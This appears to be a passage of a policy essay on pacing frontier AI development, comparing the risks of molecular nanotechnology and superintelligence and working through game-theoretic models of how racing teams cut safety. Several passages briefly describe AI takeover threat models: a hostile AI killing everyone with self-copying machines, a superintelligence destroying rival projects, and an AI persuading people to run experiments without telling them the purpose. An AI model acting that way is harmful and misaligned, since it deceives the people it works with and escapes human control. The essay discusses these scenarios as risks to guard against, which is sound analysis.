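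Amodei's position is closer to Aschenbrenner's than it may seem. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States, and he wants tighter chip controls and better protection against model theft. In effect, he would enlarge the American lead and use some of it to work on safety. Sinha points out that under this plan the United States would have to slow down and pull further ahead at the same time. The Chinese government might well conclude that the plan was aimed at China. *The Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called it an attempt to hold the country back with "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", in a passage Alberto quotes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

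### Whether pacing would protect the leading companies

Many critics suspect that pacing would mainly benefit Anthropic. According to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, said the proposal smacked of "regulatory capture", meaning that leading companies would use the rules to hold back newer rivals. If every model above a certain level needed an expensive certificate, a company with billions in revenue could easily afford one, but a new company might never get started. Sinha says such a rule would lock in the companies' ranking on the day it took effect.

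In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes a similar complaint from the other side of politics. He accepts that Amodei is sincere, but notes that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He thinks that all the proposals would help the company, and that it would drop them if they hindered it.

The charge fits some forms of pacing better than others. A limit on how quickly the best models may improve would hold back their makers, so rivals could catch up until they reached the limit too. Certificates and audits are more likely to keep rivals out. The motive is also less clear than the critics suggest. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic in March, and as Sinha remarks, "One does not usually capture a regulator that is punishing you." But Amodei did say that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage",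 which a cartel would also want.

Karpf has a more practical objection to the embedded evaluators. They would work in a company's offices as its guests, without the state power that backs the bank supervisors Amodei cites as a precedent. If they earn a fifth of what the employees around them earn, many will eventually apply for jobs at the company, and if the industry's backers pay them well, they will hardly be independent. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at its client Enron.

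In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) partly answered this by proposing legislation that would require embedded evaluators, risk assessments and independent audits, and set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. A law could give evaluators powers that a company could not withdraw. Without one, they depend on the company's good will. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who wants much stronger measures, reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that evaluators have not received the full access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

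Sacks also asked why a worried company should need anyone's permission to slow down. If its unreleased models were so frightening, he argued, it could hold them back, and it would have good reason to, since it could face huge lawsuits if they enabled a damaging cyberattack. This is a fair point about any single model, but a company that slows down alone does nothing about its rivals' models, which may be just as dangerous. Fortune (2026) reports that staff at AI companies had made the same point in an open letter in July, which asked for tools that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at once. Lawsuits also come only after the damage, and they can't compensate people killed in a catastrophe.

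Mowshowitz criticizes the plan for asking too little. Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits would be so great, and he believes AI can be built safely. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. This is a good question because a pause that China joined would remove only his first reason.

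### An AI to hold the others back

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, proposed in 2012 that an "AI Nanny" might restrain technological development where treaties could not. It would be somewhat more intelligent than people but strongly inhibited from rapidly increasing its own intelligence or changing its goals. It would watch the world through a surveillance system and use robots to stop anyone from developing technologies that humanity did not yet understand. After a fixed period, perhaps two centuries, it would hand over to a more intelligent successor.

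This would be an answer to Vinge, since a ban is much more likely to hold if something watches everyone all the time. It would also cover both nanotechnology and AI, so nobody would have to worry about which came first. Humanity would have time to study superintelligence without a rival or a terrorist forcing it to rush.

But people would first have to build the Nanny, and that would itself be a race. Whoever controlled its goals would control the world, so other states would hurry to build their own, or attack before it was ready. A developer would have the usual reasons to cut corners, and mistakes in an AI designed to resist changes to its goals could last for centuries. Limiting its intelligence is a weak safeguard, because it must still be clever enough to outwit every secret laboratory on Earth, and a team that could build such an AI could probably also build one without the limits.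 States might avoid the race by building the Nanny jointly, but states that trusted each other enough to do that could probably agree to slow down without a Nanny.

### The facts in dispute

Much of the quarrel comes down to three factual questions.

- **Is molecular nanotechnology near?** If it is, slowing AI could leave humanity facing nanowar without help, as Yudkowsky feared in 1999, and any agreement would have to cover both technologies. If it is far off, or will come only with the help of advanced AI, slowing AI costs much less, and giving up nanotechnology for now costs almost nothing.

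- **Does rivalry make developers less safe?** Aschenbrenner's plan works badly if a country must become careless to get ahead. Amodei admits that commercial pressure can cause a "race to the bottom", but he also describes a "race to the top", in which good practices spread because people want to work for the company that has them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says that those companies then become much more interested in it. Mowshowitz replies that a company has to stay near the front to have this influence, and so encourages everyone else to race to superintelligence as well.

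- **Can restraint hold?** Joy and Amodei both need it to, though Joy needs it for much longer. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests left out underground explosions, because other countries could not reliably detect them. AI presents a similar difficulty, since a data centre that is training a more powerful successor looks from outside like one that is answering questions about recipes, as Sinha puts it. Inspectors inside the building could tell the difference, provided they knew where the building was. Large data centres are hard to hide, but Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. An agreement would then have to watch far more people, or have used the time before that to make the technology safe.

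## Whether molecular nanotechnology is AI's rival or its product

The first question depends on whether ordinary research could produce assemblers before anyone has a superintelligence. The evidence mostly suggests that advanced AI will come first, although laboratory results from 2025 and 2026 have largely answered one of the best-known objections to assemblers.

### The case in *Nanosystems*

A molecular machine has to hold its tools steady while heat makes its atoms jiggle. In *Nanosystems*, Drexler treated the machine's arm as a spring. The tip's typical position error is √(*kT*/*s*), where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, *T* is the absolute temperature and *s* is the arm's stiffness. At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre wobbles by about 0.02 nanometres. Bonded carbon atoms are about 0.15 nanometres apart, so the tool would nearly always hit the right one.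 With a stiffness of only 0.1 newtons per metre, the arm would wobble by 0.2 nanometres and often miss. This is why Drexler wanted to build with stiff, diamond-like materials instead of protein. He also proposed running the machinery in a vacuum so that stray molecules could not react with the tools.

Small machines can work quickly because their parts don't have far to go. If a robot arm one metre long takes a second to make a movement, an arm a ten-millionth as long, moving at the same speed, makes the same movement in a ten-millionth of a second. That is ten million movements a second, so Drexler's figure of a million operations a second is modest.

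Calculations like these can show that a machine would work once built, but not how to build the first one. The US National Academy of Sciences reviewed the idea at Congress's request. According to Open Philanthropy, the Academy identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations but did not consider them a reliable guide to what future factories could do. It concluded that nobody could yet predict the factories' speed, error rates or range of products. The Royal Society was more dismissive, saying it had seen no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible. Jacob (2024), in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, found that the mathematics works well enough to be interesting, even if the machines would be slower or weaker than Drexler suggested. But he could find only a handful of relevant experiments.

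### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, an article from a cryonics publication, summarises his two objections. The "fat fingers" objection is that a reaction involves many neighbouring atoms, and there isn't room for enough fingers to control them all, since the fingers are made of atoms too. The "sticky fingers" objection is that if a tool bonds to an atom strongly enough to carry it, the tool may be unable to release it. Drexler replied that his machines would have no fingers. Each tool would carry a reactive fragment already bonded to it, and the shape of the tool and the strengths of the competing bonds would determine what happened on contact.

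This answers the first objection better than the second. In the early 2000s, Robert Freitas, Ralph Merkle and colleagues simulated a tool designed to place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The tool was bonded to the pair, and once the pair had also bonded to the surface, the tool had to pull away and leave it behind. The pair often came away with the tool. With germanium atoms holding the pair, the tool failed in four simulations out of five, and with silicon it failed every time. In a later, more elaborate simulation, the germanium tool succeeded every time. The first study also found that two loaded tools would fuse if they touched, which is a problem for a factory that needs enormous numbers of them.

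Freitas and Merkle hoped to have massively parallel assembly by 2023 and commercial nanofactories by 2030. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who had been sceptical of the idea, agreed to try the experiments. In ten months his group got only a few blurred images of a diamond surface, and then switched to silicon, which is much easier to prepare.

### What the laboratory can do now

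Freitas and Merkle now co-author papers from CBN Nano Technologies. The company started as Nanofactory Corporation, and a Canadian banknote printer bought it in 2017, according to Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science*.

*Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) describes a microscope that reverses the usual arrangement. An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope has a sharp metal tip, and the experimenter often doesn't know how the tip's last few atoms are arranged. The inverted version replaces the tip with a flat piece of silicon and has tall, identical molecules scattered on the surface below it. Each molecule acts as an upward-pointing tip, which images the silicon above it and can also react with that silicon, making the silicon the workpiece.

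To place carbon, the researchers first remove two hydrogen atoms from the workpiece, leaving two sites where a bond can form. They use a voltage to knock a protective iodine atom off one of the molecules, which exposes a reactive pair of carbon atoms. They line the molecule up with the chosen site, set the voltage to zero, and repeatedly bring the surfaces together and apart, moving 50 trillionths of a metre closer each time until something changes. If the step works, the carbon pair bonds to the silicon and breaks away from the molecule. They then move to a fresh molecule and use it to look at the result.

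The table gives the success rates from Barrera and colleagues, from Cowie and colleagues, and from *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*.

| Operation | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one hydrogen atom | 27 of 28 | 96% |
| Place a carbon pair on prepared silicon | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extend one pair into a four-carbon chain | 45 of 49 | 92% |
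| Extend the other pair | 27 of 32 | 84% |
| Place a carbon pair on bare silicon | 107 of 197 | 54% |
| Remove a silicon atom with a redesigned tool | 163 of 163 | 100% |

The result on bare silicon shows that the sticky fingers problem is real. In many of the failures, the tool kept its carbon and pulled a silicon atom out of the surface. But the researchers could control the problem. Preparing the site with hydrogen raised the success rate from 54% to 93%. They also made the tool stickier on purpose, by shortening its legs and replacing its germanium atom with carbon, and the new tool removed silicon every time. Biostasis concludes that, at least in these systems, Smalley's problems are matters of design and not fundamental prohibitions. Biostasis isn't neutral, because it hopes that nanotechnology will one day repair frozen patients, but the conclusion seems right.

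The structures are still tiny. The largest carbon pattern is an X made of nine pairs, or 18 atoms, and the longest continuous chain has four. Most of the work took place at 4 degrees above absolute zero, although the silicon-removing tool also worked at 77.

The error rates are still much too high for a factory. Multiplying the four success rates for building two four-carbon chains side by side gives about a 70% chance of completing all eight atoms. One design inspired by *Nanosystems*, a gear of about 3,500 atoms, would take 1,750 steps if each step added two atoms. An even chance of finishing it without a mistake would require an error rate of about 1 in 2,500. The error rate for placing a carbon pair on prepared silicon is currently about 1 in 15. Even the tool with the perfect record could have an error rate of nearly 2%, since 163 successes in a row are too few to rule that out.

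Builders can repair mistakes if they notice them. The CBN team once used another tool to remove a stray silicon atom from the surface. But inspecting after every step is slow, each tool works only once before it needs reloading, and nobody has shown how to reload one. The papers are also preprints from a single company, which has filed patents on the work and keeps the data as its intellectual property. It would be good to see another laboratory repeat the results.

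### Why simulation is not enough

Engineers might need few experiments if they could test molecular machines reliably on a computer. But exact quantum calculations are impossible for anything this large, so chemists use approximations, and the computing time for the standard one grows roughly as the cube of the number of atoms. If a calculation on 200 atoms takes an hour, the same calculation on the 3,500-atom gear takes about seven months, and simulating the gear in motion would mean repeating it thousands of times. Machine learning can imitate these calculations in much less time, but a program trained on approximate results will usually reproduce their errors.

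Small errors in calculated bond strengths can change the predicted outcome. For a carbon pair to stay on the silicon, its bond to the tool must break before its bond to the surface does. Cowie and colleagues calculated the strengths of the two bonds using small stand-in molecules and found the bond to the tool about 1% stronger. This suggests that the carbon should usually stay on the tool, but in the experiment the tool usually released it. A fuller simulation of the tool and the surface predicted the correct result, much as a fuller simulation had reversed an unfavorable result for the germanium tool on diamond. Without the experiment, an engineer would have had to guess which simulation to believe.

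### The race that governments had instead

President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000, and Japan, South Korea, China and the European Union soon started or expanded their own programmes. Governments competed over materials, electronics and medicine. The American programme neglected assemblers, even though the National Academy of Sciences had recommended funding experiments to test the idea.

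Few people had a reason to fund work on molecular nanotechnology. *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast* argues that academics showed little interest in the kind of vision that would have made the research prestigious, and that investors and big companies were put off by having to wait perhaps ten to twenty years for a return. The first few steps towards an assembler produce little that anyone can sell. A government could have funded the work anyway if it had feared a rival's assemblers, but few scientists thought anyone was about to build one.

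This is fairly weak evidence against Gubrud's expectation that states would race for fear of being second, because states can't fear losing a race for something they consider impossible. A convincing demonstration could change their minds, and acting on the fear would not cost much. Richard Jones, a physicist who has criticised many of Drexler's ideas, told Open Philanthropy that about $150 million over ten years would significantly enlarge the field. That is $15 million a year, or 1% of the American nanotechnology budget for 2015. The Canadian government already helps fund CBN through an industrial innovation programme.

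### How long it might take without a superintelligence

Of the five people Open Philanthropy interviewed, Drexler and Phoenix gave the shortest timelines for molecular nanotechnology. They thought a dangerous or transformative form might be possible within a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed. That investment never came, so their estimate remains untested. The interviewees thought that someone who watched the field closely would be very unlikely to be taken by surprise unless a government ran a secret crash programme.

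A researcher with a relevant doctorate reached a similar view on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022, after months of work on the subject. He put the chance that advanced nanotechnology is possible at 20–70%, and his median date for it, if it is possible, was 2110. He expected a long period of development with clear warning signs. He guessed that nanotechnology had a 1–2% chance of arriving by 2040 without transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. He put the chance of it arriving by 2040 with the help of such AI at about 3%, which he got by multiplying a 16% chance of the AI, a 50% chance that nanotechnology is possible and a 40% chance that the AI would lead to it in time.

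He warned that these numbers were unstable, but he already estimated that AI was the more likely route. Many people now expect transformative AI much sooner than he did. If we raise the 16% to 60% and keep his other numbers the same, the chance of nanotechnology by 2040 through AI rises to 12%, about eight times the chance without AI.

A computational physicist was more pessimistic on the same forum in 2023. He was responding to Yudkowsky's suggestion that a hostile AI might kill everyone with "diamondoid bacteria", apparently Yudkowsky's own term for microscopic self-copying machines made of diamond-like material. The physicist guessed that nanofactories would take at least sixty years at the current rate of research, if they were ever built. One of his reasons was that researchers had failed to place even one pair of carbon atoms on a surface. They have now done that, though on silicon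 rather than diamond. His other reasons still hold. A self-copying machine would need to gather its own carbon, find energy, and keep thousands of tools from sticking together, and nobody has begun to demonstrate any of this with stiff molecular machinery.

All three assessments imply that assemblers are unlikely to appear suddenly through ordinary research. They differ more about whether assemblers will ever appear. The 2022 forecaster expected a long warning, and thought surprisingly quick progress with scanning microscopes was perhaps the most likely reason he would be wrong. CBN uses scanning microscopes, so its results should raise his 1–2% estimate somewhat. I wouldn't raise it very much, because going from 18 atoms to a factory is much harder than going from none to 18.

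### What a superintelligence could speed up

*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence could develop molecular nanotechnology quickly. Algae are solar-powered factories that can double their numbers in less than a day, which shows that self-copying machines are possible. Evolution is a poor designer because it can keep only changes that help immediately. An arm for placing atoms is useless until complete, so evolution would be unlikely to find one even if it were fairly easy to build.

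Yudkowsky and Soares suggest building such an arm by starting with proteins. Ribosomes make only proteins, but proteins can assemble other materials, as they do when the body makes bone. A designer could use proteins to build small tools from a stiffer material, and then use those tools to build better ones. In the supplement, they treat this as mostly a problem of thinking, and they expect a superintelligence to think at least 10,000 times faster than people. They accept that it would have to run experiments, but doubt that these would take very long.

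Protein design is the best test of this argument so far. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins that might each have taken a laboratory months or years to work out. Other programs design new proteins, which living cells can make in huge numbers. That would help with one of the worst problems of CBN's method, which is that it builds one thing at a time. But AlphaFold learned from more than 100,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over decades, while the main sequence of experiments by Cowie and colleagues contains 351 attempts. A superintelligence might learn much more from each attempt, but it would probably still need a lot more data.

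Proteins are also soft, so by Drexler's formula they wobble too much for the precise work he had in mind. Drexler still prefers to start with them and move gradually to stiffer materials. Jones doubts that soft machines can build hard ones, and no experiment has settled the matter.

Faster thinking shortens only the thinking part of the work. Suppose people would need sixty years to develop nanofactories and would spend half of that time waiting for experiments. An AI that thought 10,000 times faster would still need about thirty years. If experiments took up only a tenth of the time, it would need about six. To finish in one year, it would also have to shorten the waiting, by choosing better experiments or running many at once. It could probably do a good deal of both, especially if people gave it automated laboratories. A few years therefore seems more plausible than the morning in Yudkowsky's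 old timeline, but nobody has good evidence about how many experiments the AI would need.

### If AI comes first

If superintelligence is the practical route to assemblers, states competing to build it are also competing for nanotechnology, whether or not they realise it. The leader in AI would probably get the designs first, and according to the supplement, a lead of only months could then be enough for it to destroy every competitor. A treaty that covered only nanotechnology would come too late in the process, because a country could prepare to develop nanotechnology by building better AI.

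The old reason for hurrying AI is also much weaker. The 2022 forecaster's 1–2% chance by 2040 is less than a tenth of a percentage point a year. His median of 2110, combined with even odds that the technology is possible, implies an average of about 0.3 points a year. At these rates, delaying AI by ten years adds roughly one to three points to the chance that nanotechnology comes first. In the earlier example, that adds less than half a point to total risk, which even a small improvement in AI safety during those ten years would outweigh.

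The need for experiments could give people a chance to intervene. An AI that had worked out how to build an assembler would still need microscopes, vacuum chambers or a supply of made-to-order DNA. Governments could monitor who buys these and restrict which laboratories an AI may control. These measures would be much less effective if automated laboratories were already common, or if the AI could persuade people to do the work without telling them what it was for.

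### What would reverse this judgement

The most important finding would be a molecular machine, built without the help of a superintelligence, that can make working parts for another machine like itself. The number of machines could then double repeatedly, and the earlier years of slow progress would be little help in predicting what came next. Some earlier results would also matter: a tool that reloads itself, thousands of operations in a row without human help, or an error rate closer to 1 in 2,500 than 1 in 15. If several of these came within a few years and other laboratories confirmed them, nanotechnology might well arrive before a superintelligence that was still decades away. Bostrom's argument for developing superintelligence first would then deserve serious attention again.

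AI well short of superintelligence could produce the same result. It might run laboratories and improve simulations well enough to develop assemblers while an agreement held back more general systems. An agreement to slow AI should therefore cover the use of weaker AI in this research, or at least require someone to monitor it.

A large government programme would be another warning sign, particularly if the scientists involved stopped publishing. Outsiders would notice if a whole academic field stopped publishing, but they could easily misread a lack of publications from one company that already keeps its data private.

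## How a race leads competitors to cut safety

A government racing to build assemblers before its rivals would have a reason to skip precautions, as an AI company does today. Developers seldom announce which tests they skipped, so it is hard to observe how much safety they would give up. Researchers have therefore modeled what rational competitors would do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short paper, is the best-known attempt and has influenced most of the later models.

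In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − *s*.

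A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The paper leaves out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

The number µ measures how much capability matters compared with taking risks. A team that drops all its precautions gains one point. If µ is 0.1, capabilities range only from 0 to 0.1, so that point outweighs any difference in capability. If µ is 10, they range from 0 to 10, and the point helps only against a fairly close rival.

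### Why two careful teams don't stay careful

Suppose there are two teams, µ is 1.5 and *e* is 1. Neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and his co-authors thought this lack of knowledge was close to the state of AI research in 2013, since organisations knew their staff and money but not how hard AI would be to build.

If both teams are completely safe, each has a 50% chance of winning with an AI that works. If one team cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 56.4%, and its chance of winning with an AI that works rises to 50.8% (0.9 × 56.4%). The team gains little, but its rival's chance falls to 43.6%, so the rival has a good reason to cut safety too.

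The cuts stop at a Nash equilibrium, where no team gains by changing only its own choice. To find it, suppose all *n* teams have chosen the same safety level *s*, and one team considers cutting its own level by a tiny amount ε.

- The cut raises the team's chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *e* if the AI works, which it does with probability *s*. The expected gain is therefore ε*se*/µ.
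- The team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now more likely to fail by ε. The expected loss is ε/*n*.

At the equilibrium these are equal, so *se*/µ = 1/*n*, which gives

*s* = µ/(*en*).

If µ is at least *en*, this comes to 1 or more, and the teams take full precautions. In the example it is 1.5/2, or 0.75, so the risk of disaster is 25%. Each team's chance of winning with an AI that works is now 37.5%, down from 50%. Neither team has gained an advantage, and one that returned to full safety alone would do even worse.

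### How knowledge changes the risk

If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', a team with capability *x* chooses a safety level of *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Weaker teams therefore take less care. They seldom win, so their own lack of safety seldom harms them, whereas a strong team will probably win and face the risks of the AI it builds.

If everyone's capability is public, only the two strongest teams matter. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses a safety level of *s*. To overtake it, the second team would have to choose a safety level more than Δ lower, so its AI would work with a probability of at most *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. It has no reason to try to overtake the leader as long as *s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader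 therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or 1 if its lead is larger than *e*. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader's AI has a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

The table gives the overall risk of disaster at µ = 1.5, averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have.

| Race | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
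| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

Safety is highest in every row when teams know nothing about capabilities. In the first row, all such teams choose a safety of 0.75, including weak teams, which don't know they are weak. Once teams know their own capabilities, only a team with the maximum capability of 1.5 chooses that much safety, and all others choose less. The winner's capability averages 1, which gives a safety of 0.5.

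Public information makes close races the dangerous ones. A leader far ahead can afford to be careful, but two teams that know they are almost level will give up nearly all their safety. With two teams the average lead is 0.5, so at an enmity of 1 the average safety is about a half again. (It is slightly less because a lead of more than 1 can't buy any extra safety.)

Public information is slightly safer than private information in the last row, because enmity has a stronger effect when the teams can see each other. At an enmity of 0.5, the second team gives up whenever it is more than 0.5 behind, which happens in 44% of races, and the leader then takes no risk. Halving the enmity doubles a leader's safety under public information, up to a maximum of 1, but raises a team's safety by only a third under private information, from *x*/2 to *x*/1.5.

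Armstrong and colleagues suggested encouraging teams to share information when enmity is low and capability matters little, and to keep it private when enmity is high and capability matters a lot. They warned that secrecy could destroy the trust needed for an agreement. This is a serious problem with their advice, because firms that can repeatedly adjust their speed, as in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), find it harder to slow down together when their capabilities are hidden.

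### Ability, enmity and the number of teams

Risk falls as µ rises, because the teams are further apart on average and a small cut in safety is less likely to change who wins. If µ doubles to 3 in the first row of the table, the three risks fall to 0%, 15% and 30%. As µ approaches zero, the only equilibrium is to take no precautions. Armstrong and his co-authors thought people could do little to change µ because it depends mostly on the technology, though they suggested directing research towards approaches in which risk-taking brings little advantage.

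"Racing to the Precipice" suggests that enmity is easier to change. Teams could build trust, share discoveries, adopt common aims or merge their projects. Without information, two teams at µ = 1.5 take no risk once enmity is at or below 0.75, so each team only has to consider the other's success somewhat less bad than a disaster.

That seems a modest requirement for companies. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which applies the model to firms, suggests that a firm might prefer a rival's victory to a disaster because coming first might not be an especially large advantage, or because the disaster might threaten the wider economy the firm depends on. But a company that expected to go bankrupt if it lost might see little difference between a rival's victory and a disaster, even if its employees did.

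Extra teams usually increase the risk. A team in a race of five wins only a fifth of the time, so the outcome usually depends on another team's safety, and cutting its own does it less harm. Its gain from a small cut is ε*se*/µ regardless of the number of teams. When capabilities are public, adding teams also makes the race closer, with the average gap between the top two falling from 0.5 with two teams to 0.25 with five.

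Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower it when teams' capabilities are private and capability matters a lot. If µ, the importance of capability, is 5 and enmity is 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best of five teams is seldom weak. Splitting teams up could therefore help in principle, but the new teams would have to forget what they knew about one another. Merging teams is usually better.

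### An assembler race

Armstrong and colleagues said their model could apply to other races in which the winner gains a large advantage. A race to build assemblers would be one, but µ would probably change a lot during it.

At present µ is probably high, because a laboratory that can't yet reload its molecular tools has hard chemistry problems to solve, and skipping safety reviews would hardly help. If µ is 5 and two states race with an enmity of 1, the risk is 0% without information, 5% with private information and 19% with public information.

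Once assemblers worked, states would race to build weapons or defences, and skipping a month of tests might decide who won. If µ fell to 0.5, the risk would be 75% without information and 83% in the other two cases. These values of µ are guesses, but they suggest that we could learn little from a calm research phase about how states would behave later. The danger would be smaller if limited assemblers were as efficient as the Foresight Institute claims.

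Enmity could be high even between friendly states. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, mention nanotechnology as something states might race for, and attribute enmity to both existing hostility and the harm of losing. Even bitter rivals don't take great risks to finish a slightly better fighter jet first, because losing that race does them little harm. But the first state with assemblers might be able to disarm all the others, so losing even to an ally could do a state great harm.

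The model covers only some of the nanotechnology writers' fears. The disaster it represents is an accident with the winner's technology, such as an escape of self-copying machines. Gubrud was more afraid that one side would attack before the other finished, and the teams in the model can't attack. High enmity can represent how much a state dreads its rival's victory, but in the model the state can respond only by cutting its own safety. The real risk in an assembler race could therefore be much higher than these figures, particularly in the research phase.

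### What the model leaves out

In the model, each team chooses its level of safety once, before the race starts, but real developers can change their minds when an experiment goes wrong, respond to what their rivals do, or promise to be careful as long as the others are.

In the 2013 model, competitors can't stop or wait for better safety research, because somebody always builds the AI and the model doesn't include time. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), states can decide whether to deploy a risky technology before they have learned how to reduce its risks. When the two sides are only moderately hostile, the one that is behind holds back unless it catches up with the leader. When they are very hostile, the shared risk can fall as the weaker side catches up, which makes sense if a state that is far behind and very afraid of losing will accept almost any risk. In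 the 2013 model, by contrast, a closer race is always more dangerous when information is public.

The 2013 model also assumes that each 0.1 of safety lowers a team's score by 0.1, whether it is the first 0.1 or the last. In practice, some precautions take little time, such as keeping records of what an AI does, and others could delay a product by months. If every precaution slowed a team half as much, the equilibrium without information would become *s* = 2µ/(*en*). The risk for two teams with an enmity of 1 would fall from 25% to zero, and for five teams from 70% to 40%.

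Reducing the resources that safety requires therefore has exactly the same effect as doubling µ, and people have much more control over this than over the technology itself. An automated test that takes a day instead of a month would help even if companies became no more public-spirited. Companies might use some of the savings to move faster, but in this model the net effect never increases the risk.

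### Luck, and accidents by the losers

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu and his co-authors added luck to a race between two states. If the first state's score is *k*₁ and the second's is *k*₂, the first wins with probability

1/(1 + e^(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂))),

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718 and *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. If *m* is zero, the winner is random. At an *m* of 5, a lead of 0.1 gives a 62% chance of winning, and at 10 it gives 73%. As *m* increases without limit, luck disappears and the model becomes the 2013 one.

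Luck makes the race safer because it makes cutting safety less likely to bring victory. For states without information, with µ = 1.5 and an enmity of 1, the formula gives a risk of 25% without luck, 17% when *m* is 10 and 8% when *m* is 5. When *m* is 2, neither state cuts safety.

Luck also affects whether public or private information is safer. In a simulation with µ = 1.44 and an enmity (*e*) of 0.9, public information was safer when *m* was below about 6 and more dangerous above it. States that know they are almost level have the most to gain from a small cut in safety, so they become much more careful once that gain is uncertain. States that don't know their rival's capability respond more slowly. But secrecy may not be much safer even in very decisive races. With no luck at all, the 2013 formulas give a risk of about 49.5% for both public and private information at these values of µ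 and *e*.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect *m* to be low early in a field, when nobody knows which efforts will succeed, and to rise as the technology gets closer. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb was possible. The United States spent 0.4% of its national income on the project in 1944, and tested the bomb even though some of its scientists still worried about igniting the atmosphere. They also warn that exaggerated claims of rapid progress can make a race more dangerous, because developers who believe them think small cuts in safety will be decisive.

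The paper's other cases fit the model less closely. In the late 1950s, the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles, and the United States, thinking it was far behind, built its own as fast as it could. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Private information clearly made that race worse, but the main danger was nuclear war, and building more missiles is different from skipping safety tests. The paper gives one example for each combination of public or private information and a small or large gap. With so many arms races to choose from, finding one for each is unsurprising.

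The results are more worrying if the losers can cause accidents too. In the 2013 model only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, but companies test and release many models before anyone wins, and the one in second place can also lose control of its AI. Emery-Xu and his co-authors therefore let overall safety depend partly on the loser. If both sides count equally, two states without information at µ = 1.5 and an enmity of 1 choose a safety of 0.375 instead of 0.75, and the risk rises from 25% to 62.5%. They choose less safety because each side's precautions slow it down as much as before but do only half as much to reduce the risk.

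A careless state can also make its rival less careful. When a democracy that greatly fears a disaster races an autocracy that fears it less, the democracy takes fewer precautions than it would against another democracy. The paper assumes that autocracies fear disasters less, which may be true on average but won't be true of every government.

### Racing when everyone would rather not

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that must divide limited resources between speed and safety. A company that spends more on speed is more likely to reach AGI first, but has less to spend on making it safe. Spending more on safety lowers the risk but delays AGI. The 2013 model leaves out this delay, so the newer model is more realistic in one important way.

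If the same total resources are split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. Above a critical number of companies, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to leave it worse off. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the authors work, quotes Wioletta Dziuda as saying they do so "because other firms are racing." A company that quits is still exposed to any catastrophe AGI causes, so it may as well stay in and try to win.

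For example, suppose four equal companies are racing, and there is a 60% chance that AGI will be catastrophic. Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −1. Each company's expected payoff is 0.4 × 0.25 − 0.6, or −0.5, so all four would prefer that nobody built AGI. If one quits and the risk falls to 55%, its expected payoff is −0.55, which is worse than staying. Quitting would make sense only if it brought the risk below 50%.

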